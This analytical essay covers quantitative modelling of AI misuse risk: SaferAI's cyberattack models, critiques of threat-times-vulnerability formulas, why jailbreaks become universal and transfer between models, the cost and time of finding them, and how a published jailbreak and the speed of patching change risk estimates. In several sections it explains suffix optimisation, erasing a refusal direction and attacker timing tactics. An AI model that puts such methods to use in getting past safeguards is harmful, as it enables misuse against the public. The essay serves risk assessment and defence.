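In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a more general approach with outside collaborators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. These range from an amateur redirecting company invoices on a budget of up to $1,000 to a leading state's top unit stealing missile designs. The model for each attack has the four factors of the population formula: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage.

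The chance of success is a product over the steps of an attack, because an attacker has to complete all of them. One model covers ransomware attacks on small firms by criminal groups of about ten people. Without AI, Murray and colleagues put the chance of breaking in at 60%. The later steps, each conditional on the one before, are running the attackers' own code (50%), gaining wider privileges (70%), spreading through the network (65%), encrypting the data (80%) and getting paid (about 30%). Together they give

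$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.30 \approx 3.3\%,$$

leaving aside steps that nearly always succeed. If AI raised each of these six probabilities by a tenth of its value, the product would rise to 5.8%, so small improvements at every step can add up to a large one.

Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks to connect the factors with what AI can do. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimate each factor assuming that attackers have an AI that can solve every task up to a given difficulty. A Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, then links the benchmark scores to the four factors and the steps.

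The estimates for ransomware against small firms came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Repeating this for the other eight models would have been too much work, so the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different security experts for those, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

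A simulation combines the experts' estimates. In each round, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round preserves the difference between experts who are pessimistic about every factor and those who are optimistic about every factor. After many rounds, the results form a distribution of the expected annual damage.

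In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and the increase was largest for the amateur phishing scenario. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the damage much further. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

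In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected damage fell. The simulated experts thought that current AI might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But at least part of the fall comes from the method. The experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetric than those in the estimates without AI, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

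Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as judging which steps of an attack defenders should look at first. Even those comparisons now need updating, because the "current" AI in the models is more than a year old.

The models also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so the success rate against safeguards doesn't appear in them. Murray and colleagues suggest adding it as a further factor. It should multiply only the increase in damage, since a criminal who fails to jailbreak a chatbot can still attack in the old way. If the damage is $R_0$ without AI and $R_1$ with full access, and a share $q$ of attackers get past the safeguards, the expected damage is

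$$R_0 + q\,(R_1 - R_0).$$

With $R_0$ at $100 million, $R_1$ at $300 million and $q$ at 20%, this is $140 million. Multiplying $R_1$ by $q$ would give $60 million, less than the damage without any AI.

### Rare attackers and uncertain counts

Criminals don't publish their failures, and many victims keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. The available data also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues collected figures for the ransomware service LockBit. Ransom payments averaged about $53,000 per attack in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023. Affiliates averaged about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the service. These figures come from different sources and may not measure the same thing, but an estimate based on the oldest would be about ten times too high for 2025.

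There may be no cases of the most serious attacks. The methodology paper notes that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons still sets an upper limit on their rate. For example, if there had been none in 20 years, one could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.15 a year. This limit only helps to predict future attacks if the rate stays the same, and a capable AI might change it. Averages also don't predict damage well when a few catastrophes cause most of it, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these separately.

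Experts disagree much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. In the Delphi study, their disagreement about these quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the predicted increase in total risk from small-firm ransomware could be more than ten times as large with the humans' estimates as with the simulated experts'. Simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight models, so those totals may well be too low.

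Records of real misuse would be better evidence. Murray and colleagues mention Anthropic's November 2025 report on what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, and an analysis of more than 12,000 incidents involving AI, based on data from Google. They still consider AI incident reports too scarce for robust statistics, and reports about old models may be weak evidence about new ones.

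A developer can't count attackers by counting banned accounts, since one person can open ten accounts and some attackers go unnoticed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and checking how many were caught both times, and a developer can do the same with malicious accounts. Suppose one monitoring system flags 120 malicious accounts and an independent one flags 100, with 40 accounts on both lists. The second system caught a third of the accounts that the first one flagged, so it presumably caught a third of all malicious accounts, which makes about 300 in total. But skilled attackers are good at avoiding both systems, so the true number is probably higher, and the estimate misses the accounts that matter most. The records also don't show how many attackers went on to cause harm, and they leave out people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

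### Attackers who change their plans

The population formula treats each attacker's behaviour as fixed, but attackers respond to safeguards and may switch to a weaker model that has none. Suppose a developer completely blocks the 500 skilled attackers in the first table, who each had a 5% chance of success with its model. If they all switch to an unguarded open-weight model that gives them a 3% chance, they still succeed 15 times on average. The block prevents 25 successes with the developer's model but reduces total successes by only 10.

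Terrorism analysts argued about this problem long before language models existed. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. The formula came from probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating the risk of accidents at nuclear reactors and similar systems.

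Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected among other things that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose half of 100 criminal groups make 2 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and the other half make 18 attempts, each with an 18% chance. The average group makes 10 attempts and the average chance is 10%, so multiplying averages gives 100 successes a year. The true expected number is $50 \times 2 \times 0.02 + 50 \times 18 \times 0.18 = 164$. Calculating the expected successes for each type of attacker and adding them up avoids this error if the types are narrow enough. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people will attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but SaferAI's models still leave out this correlation.

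*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that there is a more basic problem, because an attacker may know the defender's estimates. Suppose the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too likely to fail. The attacker will then choose the third, so publishing the ranking makes it wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will turn out to be correct.

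Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know things the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox give imaginary records of two kinds of attack.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier than A for both elite and ordinary attackers, but its overall success rate is lower because ordinary attackers make nearly all the attempts at it. A defender who can't tell the two groups apart has only the bottom row, and will conclude that A is the greater danger. If the defender then strengthens the protection against A, attackers will switch to B and succeed about twice as often. A developer that ranks jailbreak techniques by their success rates in its logs could make the same mistake.

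In another of their examples, the defender has to divide a budget between two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each of them. If the attacker always picks B, the defender should protect against B alone. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and tries A when it won't, defending against both saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending against B alone.

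The defender may not know what the attacker can find out. The table gives the expected number of deaths for three possibilities, using Brown and Cox's figures. In the last column the attacker knows whether each attack will work, and chooses A if both will.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Learns about B | Learns about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
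| Against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the defence against both, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same reasoning. (Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. Attacks do become less frequent in that case, but by these figures expected deaths don't reach their lowest level.)

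Cox had earlier recommended two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing a defence. Researchers on security games study problems like this. Adversarial risk analysis, a related field, still assigns probabilities to the attacker's actions, but derives them from a model of the attacker's decision that includes the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker wants and knows. For an AI developer, either approach would mean estimating where attackers would go after each change to the safeguards, as well as how many the change would stop.

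Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the formula, replied that intelligence analysts already account for terrorists' knowledge and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Brown and Cox are right on both points, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice.

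The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a more moderate view. It called threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into parts, but defined risk as a function of the three, not necessarily their product. It also cited Cox on the pitfalls of risk analysis tools, which it considered sometimes minor and sometimes serious enough to invalidate the results.

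### Why the modellers still want numbers

Murray and colleagues concede much of this. Their models don't include new defences, and they expect to revise or replace them as criminals adapt. They argue for publishing numbers anyway because numbers show where experts disagree. In the Delphi workshop, some experts thought AI would bring few new ransomware groups, because the main obstacle for newcomers is getting an established gang to accept them, not technical difficulty. LockBit, for example, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Nobody would have noticed this disagreement if both sides had merely agreed that AI "significantly" increases the risk. Researchers could now investigate which of these is happening.

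Numbers also make some mistakes easier to catch. When Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, the reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, and it can't reveal errors that all experts share. Brown and Cox cite research by Philip Tetlock to argue that expert forecasts of what other countries, fighters and political leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Nine experts can agree and still be wrong if the attackers know something that none of them does.

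The better test is whether predictions come true. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, something in the model is probably wrong. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. Attributing the increase to AI would be difficult, because AI models and the criminals' methods change at the same time. But since the model predicts the number of attacks separately from their success rate and the damage they do, a failed prediction would at least show which estimate to revise first.

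## Attacks that work across many requests and many models

Clymer and colleagues assume in their misuse model that attempts are independent, but this assumption can fail when attackers share jailbreaks. Even one attacker's attempts are rarely independent, because an attack that works on one request often works on the next, and an attack developed on one model may work on another.

Let $s(a, r, m)$ be the probability that attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $r$ from model $m$. The attack is universal against $m$ if $s$ is high for most requests. It transfers if someone developed it on $m$ and $s$ is also high for a different model. An attack can have either property without the other. A trick that exploits a quirk of one company's filter might work on every request to that company's model but on no other model. Text added to the end of a prompt and tuned for a single request might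 work for that request on several models.

### What counts as universal

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain. They used five domains with 72 requests each. (In their methods section, they give the threshold as "at least 75%", which lowers the minimum from 55 requests to 54.) Most of the universal jailbreaks they found by random search worked in only one domain, whereas many of the expert-made ones worked in three or more.

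The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model, but gives no percentage. It adds that those the Institute found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* refers instead to a range of "harmful request categories". Taken literally, this is stricter, because a jailbreak that works only for biology covers one category. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) defines universal jailbreaks by their use, as jailbreaks that let someone carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model.

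Clymer and colleagues' safety case leads to a similar functional definition. Its central measurement is the time a person needs to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. In those terms, a jailbreak is universal if, once someone has spent the time to find it, each further request takes almost no extra time.

The difference matters to an attacker whose project needs, say, ten particular answers. If a jailbreak works on a random three quarters of requests, the chance that it gets all ten is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, so the attacker will probably need another method for the remaining two or three. A jailbreak that works on only 30% of requests falls far short of the threshold, but it is enough if all ten questions are among that 30%. Anthropic's first classifier trial came closer to the functional definition, since it required one method to answer all ten of the trial's questions.

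### From image perturbations to suffixes

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, described the first well-known universal attacks, which were on image classifiers. Their program went through a set of photographs, building up a single faint pattern. Whenever the pattern did not change the network's answer for a photograph, the program added the smallest change that would do so, then shrank the result so that no pixel changed by more than 10 of the 255 brightness levels. The finished pattern changed between 78% and 94% of the answers on photographs the program had never used, depending on the network. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, changed more than half the answers of every other network they tested.

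The proposed explanation for this is the shape of the decision boundaries. For many different photographs, the shortest way across the boundary lies in roughly the same few directions. A random pattern built from the 100 most common directions changed about 38% of answers, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues described a similar attack on text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). Putting the same short string of words in front of every input cut a classifier's accuracy on one type of sentence pair from 90% to below 1%.

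Zou, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program adjusts a suffix, a string of tokens at the end of a harmful request, to make open models more likely to begin their reply by agreeing. It does this for many requests and several models at once, which favours suffixes that don't depend on the details of any one request or model. The suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers couldn't see. GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to well over 80% of requests, Google's PaLM-2 to 66%, GPT-4 to about half and Claude 2 to only 2%.

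The method still works when an attacker has the model's weights, though newer models resist short searches better. With ten steps per request, Ehghaghi and colleagues succeeded on 99% of requests to the small Qwen2.5-0.5B, 36% of those to Qwen3 4B and 31% of those to the fine-tuned version of Tulu 3. Zou and colleagues had used hundreds of steps, so these figures don't show that a longer search would fail. The suffixes tend to look like gibberish, which makes them easy to filter unless the attacker adapts them to the filter.

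Transfer was weaker in the same study. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on one open model and sent them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed system. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests within ten queries. The success rate rose over the first few queries and then levelled off, so more computation on the first model would probably not have helped much. Some of these successes may not be due to transfer, since many models eventually answer a harmful request if someone simply repeats it.

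It is not clear which model the suffixes came from. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 appears in the description of the experiment, but Qwen2.5-0.5B appears in the results text, the main table and a figure. If the source was the small Qwen model, which seems more likely, the attacker saved a great deal of computation, and success fell from 99% on the source to 15% on a larger model from the same family. If it was Tulu 3, which is built on Llama, the attack transferred between model families, and the 15% success rate is more impressive.

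### Why attacks transfer

Models might share weaknesses because they learned from similar data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this by training networks on separate halves of a collection of handwritten digits. Many of the altered images that fooled one network also fooled a network trained on the other half, so networks can share weaknesses when their training data are similar but not identical. For chatbots the evidence is more circumstantial. Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna, one of the models they optimised on, had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which might be why the suffixes worked so much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2. But the difference may instead be because Claude 2 had better safeguards.

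Another possibility is that different models learn the same features, meaning the patterns they use to tell inputs apart, and that attacks exploit those features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They changed images very slightly so that a network gave a wrong label, for example "cat" for a dog, and then trained a new network only on the altured images with their wrong labels. Almost all of these training examples look mislabelled to a person, yet the new network correctly classified up to 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, when guessing would give 10%. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that help to recognise real cats. Any network that learns those patterns from ordinary photographs will also be open to the attack.

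In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He looked for the same effect in 20 open language models, using 33 jailbreaks. Jailbreaks transferred more often between models whose internal activations were similar on harmless prompts. When they trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless prompts, jailbreaks transferred more often between the two. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but imitation also gives the models some training data in common, so it can't fully separate the effect of shared features from that of shared data. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than those that use ciphers.

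The third possible explanation is similar safety training. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that jailbreaks work because a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. Most developers train models in broadly the same way and so leave similar gaps. Refusal may also depend on a simple mechanism inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chatbots and found in each a single direction in the activations that largely controls refusal. Erasing that direction stopped most refusals across a wide range of harmful topics. This helps explain why one attack can work on many requests, since an attack that suppresses the shared mechanism doesn't have to be adapted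 to each topic.

The evidence that similar safety training causes transfer is mixed. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy found that suffixes transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. Models trained on people's preferences between answers resisted the suffixes much better than those trained only on example answers. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the opposite for Tulu 3. Extra safety training on requests in ordinary language made Qwen3 4B easier to attack with optimised suffixes.

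Attacks that still work on a model's next version are easier to explain. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without modification. Successive models usually share data, features and safety training, so a case like this fits all three explanations.

Attacks do not always transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues searched for images that jailbreak models able to read both pictures and text. Their images were universal against the models they were optimised on, but hardly ever worked on others, except near copies of those models.

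### Failures that come together

Suppose an attack $a$ comes at random from everything attackers might try, and two models fail on it with probabilities $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(a)$. The chance that both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_1 p_2] = \mathbb{E}[p_1]\,\mathbb{E}[p_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2).$$

Multiplying the two models' average failure rates leaves out the covariance between their failures. If each model fails on 1% of attacks, both fail on 0.01% when the failures are independent, but on 1% when the same attacks defeat both. For two models with the same failure rate $p$ and a correlation $\phi$ between their failures, the joint failure rate is $p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p)$. With $p = 1\%$ and $\phi = 0.1$, this is 0.11%, about eleven times the rate for independent failures.

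Two models' separate failure rates reveal little about how often the same attack works on both. In FAR.AI's counts, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of techniques were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If success on one model were independent of success on the other, about one combination would be universal against both, but the counts allow any number from 0 to 18. Of the 500 expert-made combinations, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, so at least 116 must have been universal against both, though possibly in different domains. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates in nearly every domain on both models, while others helped only with certain models or domains. Hughes and colleagues had also found that requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model were usually hard on others.

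Whether shared weaknesses help an attacker depends on how many of the models the attack has to defeat. If a developer puts a filter in front of a chatbot, an attack has to defeat both, and a shared weakness makes that much easier. A filter built from the same model as the chatbot may therefore add less protection than tests of the filter alone would indicate. But an attacker who can choose between two companies' chatbots needs only one of them to fail, so the attacker benefits if their weaknesses differ. If each chatbot fails on 1% of attacks, at least one fails on 1.99% of attacks when their failures are independent and on 1% when they share every weakness.

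Failures on different requests to the same model are correlated too. If 1,000 people each ask a chatbot a different harmful question, and each has a 1% chance of getting an answer, the expected number of answers is ten. If the outcomes are independent, the actual number will nearly always be below 25. But if the chatbot answers only when the people know a universal jailbreak, and there is a 1% chance that they all do, there is a 99% chance of no answers and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average-case failure rate is 1% either way, but a developer who can cope with 25 harmful answers may be unable to cope with 1,000.

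Correlation also reduces what a test can show. A developer who tries one jailbreak on 200 requests has 200 results but only one jailbreak. If the results for different requests have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{200}{1 + 199\rho}$$

independent results for estimating how often jailbreaks of that kind succeed. For $\rho = 0.5$, that is about two.

A large competition in November 2026 suggests that the correlation is strong in practice. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke the safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once. Yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others surely sent few messages or picked harder models,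 but the simplest explanation for most of the gap is that people differ in skill and reuse attacks that work.

### Hours of expert time

The AI Security Institute measures how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak by timing its own experts. The institute reports that they have found one in every system they tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, finding one for biological misuse took ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

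The comparison covers only two systems, and Davies, who presented the team's results, calls the measure "pretty rough". The experts used an already public attack on the first system but had to invent one for the second. If nobody had published that first attack, the first system might have taken much longer than ten minutes to break. But the team's own methods also improve over time, so the increase for an attacker of constant skill may have been more than 40-fold. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

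Companies have made most of their progress where they concentrated their efforts. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. For the latest models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

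The AI Security Institute's later work doesn't update these times. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may make hours of human work a less useful measure. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the Institute would not get access to new models from either company. It has since tested two newer OpenAI models, but the testers switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models can do (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

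### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the same difficulty in dollars. Timm and colleagues tested each random combination of techniques on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. The headline figure is the cost per universal jailbreak, which is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Grok 4.5 had 63 at $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 at $278 each, which implies about $5,000.

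An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, however, and has to be reasonably sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected cost for someone who tries combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests, tests those that pass on 103 requests in all, and stops at the first success. In simplified form it is

$$c\,(8 + 95s)\cdot\frac{1}{u}\cdot k,$$

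where $c$ is the price of an attempt, $s$ the share of combinations that pass the screen, $u$ the share that pass both tests, and $k$ a correction for successes that are near copies of each other. If an attempt costs 2 cents, $s$ is 10%, $u$ is 2% and $k$ is 2, the attacker needs 1,750 attempts and spends $35. The correction is debatable, because the expected number of random draws before a success depends only on how many combinations work, not on how similar they are.

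This method gives higher prices, from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the four domains where random search found anything. For Grok 4.5 in hacking, it gives $206, while FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 by simple division. An attacker who skips the screen pays several times more. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the prices because it stayed the same under every variation that Timm and colleagues tried.

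Neither method can estimate the cost of a universal jailbreak when none was found, which was the case for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. As with a red team's 1,000 failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on the share of combinations that work is about 0.3%, so a random search would need to try more than 330 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues conclude that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200. That is a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay less. At a share of 0.3%, about one attacker in ten would succeed for a tenth of the average cost. Timm and colleagues also give the same figure with and without the screen, although their formula implies that screening should make the search about 13 times cheaper when almost nothing passes, so the $14,200 is best taken as an order of magnitude.

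The same $14,200 limit applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The announcement is therefore wrong to describe the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. Finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain costs $58 on average.

Grading errors may partly explain the biology result. Compared with human labels, the automatic evaluator missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that succeeded on every biology request would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses can't be entirely random, because the same evaluator recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. But the higher miss rate still makes the threshold harder to reach in biology than in hacking, where the evaluator missed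 11%.

The prices include only the attacker's payments for using the model. They leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts, all of which would make a real attack more expensive. They also don't account for adaptive attacks, which might succeed where random combinations fail. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

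### Models released since September 2026

Gray Swan has tested several newer models with jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Released or tested | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

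In the November competition, the success rate per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates don't show how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. A rate of 1.4% could mean that every attempt has the same small chance of success, or that one jailbreak in 70 works on almost every request and the rest work on none, so an attacker who had that one would rarely need a second attempt.

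## How the discovery and reuse of one attack changes a risk estimate

The yearly total of 39 successes in the population example holds only while the safeguards work as well as they did in testing. If someone finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, thousands of people can use it without any skill, and the success rate jumps for all of them at once. An estimate of yearly risk therefore needs one success rate for ordinary times, another for times when a working attack is circulating, and some idea of how long those times last.

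Let $\lambda$ be the number of such discoveries per year, $T$ the time in years for which each attack stays usable, and $m$ the number of attempts that attackers make per year. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s_0$ without the attack and $s_1$ with it, the expected number of extra successes per year is

$$\lambda\, T\, m\, (s_1 - s_0).$$

Suppose a public attack raises the success rate of the 100,000 casual attackers from 0.01% to 30%. If the attack works all year, they succeed about 30,000 times instead of 10, and the total for all attackers rises from 39 to just over 30,000. If the developer blocks it after seven days and attempts are spread evenly through the year, about 1,900 casual attempts fall within that week, and the attack adds about 575 successes. That is still nearly 15 times the 39 successes expected from all attackers in a year without it.

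The damage may grow much less than the number of successes. At $1,000 per casual success, the 575 extra successes would cost $575,000, about 1.4% of the $42.5 million in damage expected from the whole population. But a jailbreak this good would probably also let casual attackers try more harmful things. If each extra success did $100,000 of damage, as a skilled attacker's does, that one week would cost $57.5 million.

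The formula counts time twice when two attacks are usable at once. If discoveries happen at random, at least one attack is usable for a share $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of the time. With one discovery a year and each attack usable for a week, this share is 1.9%, the same as the product $\lambda T$. With one discovery a week on average, it is 63%, whereas the product gives nearly 100%.

### Quiet years and bad years

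When discoveries are rare, the expected number of successes is far from the number in any actual year. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that someone publishes such an attack, and that a published attack stays usable all year. The expected number is then about 3,000 successes a year, but nine years in ten have about 39 and the tenth has about 30,000. A fraud department staffed for 3,000 cases would have almost nothing to do in most years and would be overwhelmed in a year when an attack was published.

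Past experience is a poor guide to $\lambda$. After three years without a break, the 95% upper limit on the yearly chance of one is still 63%, and few developers keep the same model in service that long. Reporting only the mean also hides a choice that somebody has to make. A company or a government might accept 3,000 small frauds every year but refuse a one in ten chance of 30,000, even though the mean is the same.

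### Attackers who wait

The figure of 575 depends on attempts being spread evenly through the year. Some attackers, however, would rather wait for a jailbreak to appear. If 20,000 of the 100,000 attempts are held back this way and all are made within the seven days, 6,000 of them succeed. The other 80,000 add about 460 successes, so the week's total is more than eleven times the formula's result. Faster patching also helps less if those who waited all act on the first day. Blocking the attack after one day instead of seven then reduces the 460 to about 66 but leaves the 6,000 unchanged.

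An attacker can also use the jailbreak while it works and save the answers for later. Someone whose project needs a hundred answers over ten weeks could collect them all in an afternoon, and blocking the jailbreak the next morning would be too late.

Both problems affect the one-month response time in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. They call the month arbitrary; it stands in for the time a developer conservatively expects to need. A month was short enough in their simulation because the risk rose slowly after the safeguards failed. The simulation starts the novices' projects on random dates, and each advances slowly while the safeguards hold. When the universal jailbreak appears, every project continues from where it is, at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. The projects take a long time even at that speed, so successes become more frequent only gradually.

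The simulation explicitly assumes that the jailbreak does not change the rate or spacing of attempts. If news of the jailbreak brought in people who had given up or had never started, the risk would cross the threshold sooner. For attempts that take only a day or so, there would be no such delay, and taking a month to respond would allow about 2,500 extra successes in the population example.

The safety case also has the developer retrain the safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. This is hard to test because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every harmful request on the list fulfilled before the next update. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update the safeguards during the test after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. They justify this by supposing that experts have judged that a novice can't benefit from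 more than three answers a day. If novices can save answers for later, that judgement is wrong, and the test makes patching look more effective than it is.

### Finding and fixing

An attack stays usable until the developer learns of it and blocks it. Suppose attackers would take 60 days on average to find a technique, and so would friendly searchers, who report what they find. The developer learns of the technique only from friendly searchers and then needs seven days to block it. Half the time, an attacker finds the technique first and can use it for 67 days on average. Across all cases, including those in which a friendly searcher finds it first, attackers can use it for about 34 days on average.

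Reducing the time to fix from seven days to one shortens this period by only about three days. Doubling the friendly searching shortens it to about 13 days, because attackers then find the attack first only a third of the time and the developer hears of their discovery sooner. Faster patching therefore helps little when a developer takes two months to notice an attack.

The developer described by Clymer and colleagues keeps red-teaming after release for this reason. Contractors and members of the public spend months looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, with the same resources as a novice attacker. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might spend. OpenAI describes a similar practice for GPT-5.6, with automated red teaming throughout deployment. It had already used the equivalent of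 more than 700,000 GPU hours on an older chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, blocks it and tests again.

A patch may block the reported attack but not small variations of it. Suppose each attack stays usable for seven days before it is patched, and someone then needs three days to find a variation that works. A working attack is then available 70% of the time, which means 21,000 successes a year in the population example. If the patch still takes seven days but blocks the whole technique, and finding a new technique takes 133 days, a working attack is available 5% of the time and there are 1,500 successes a year.

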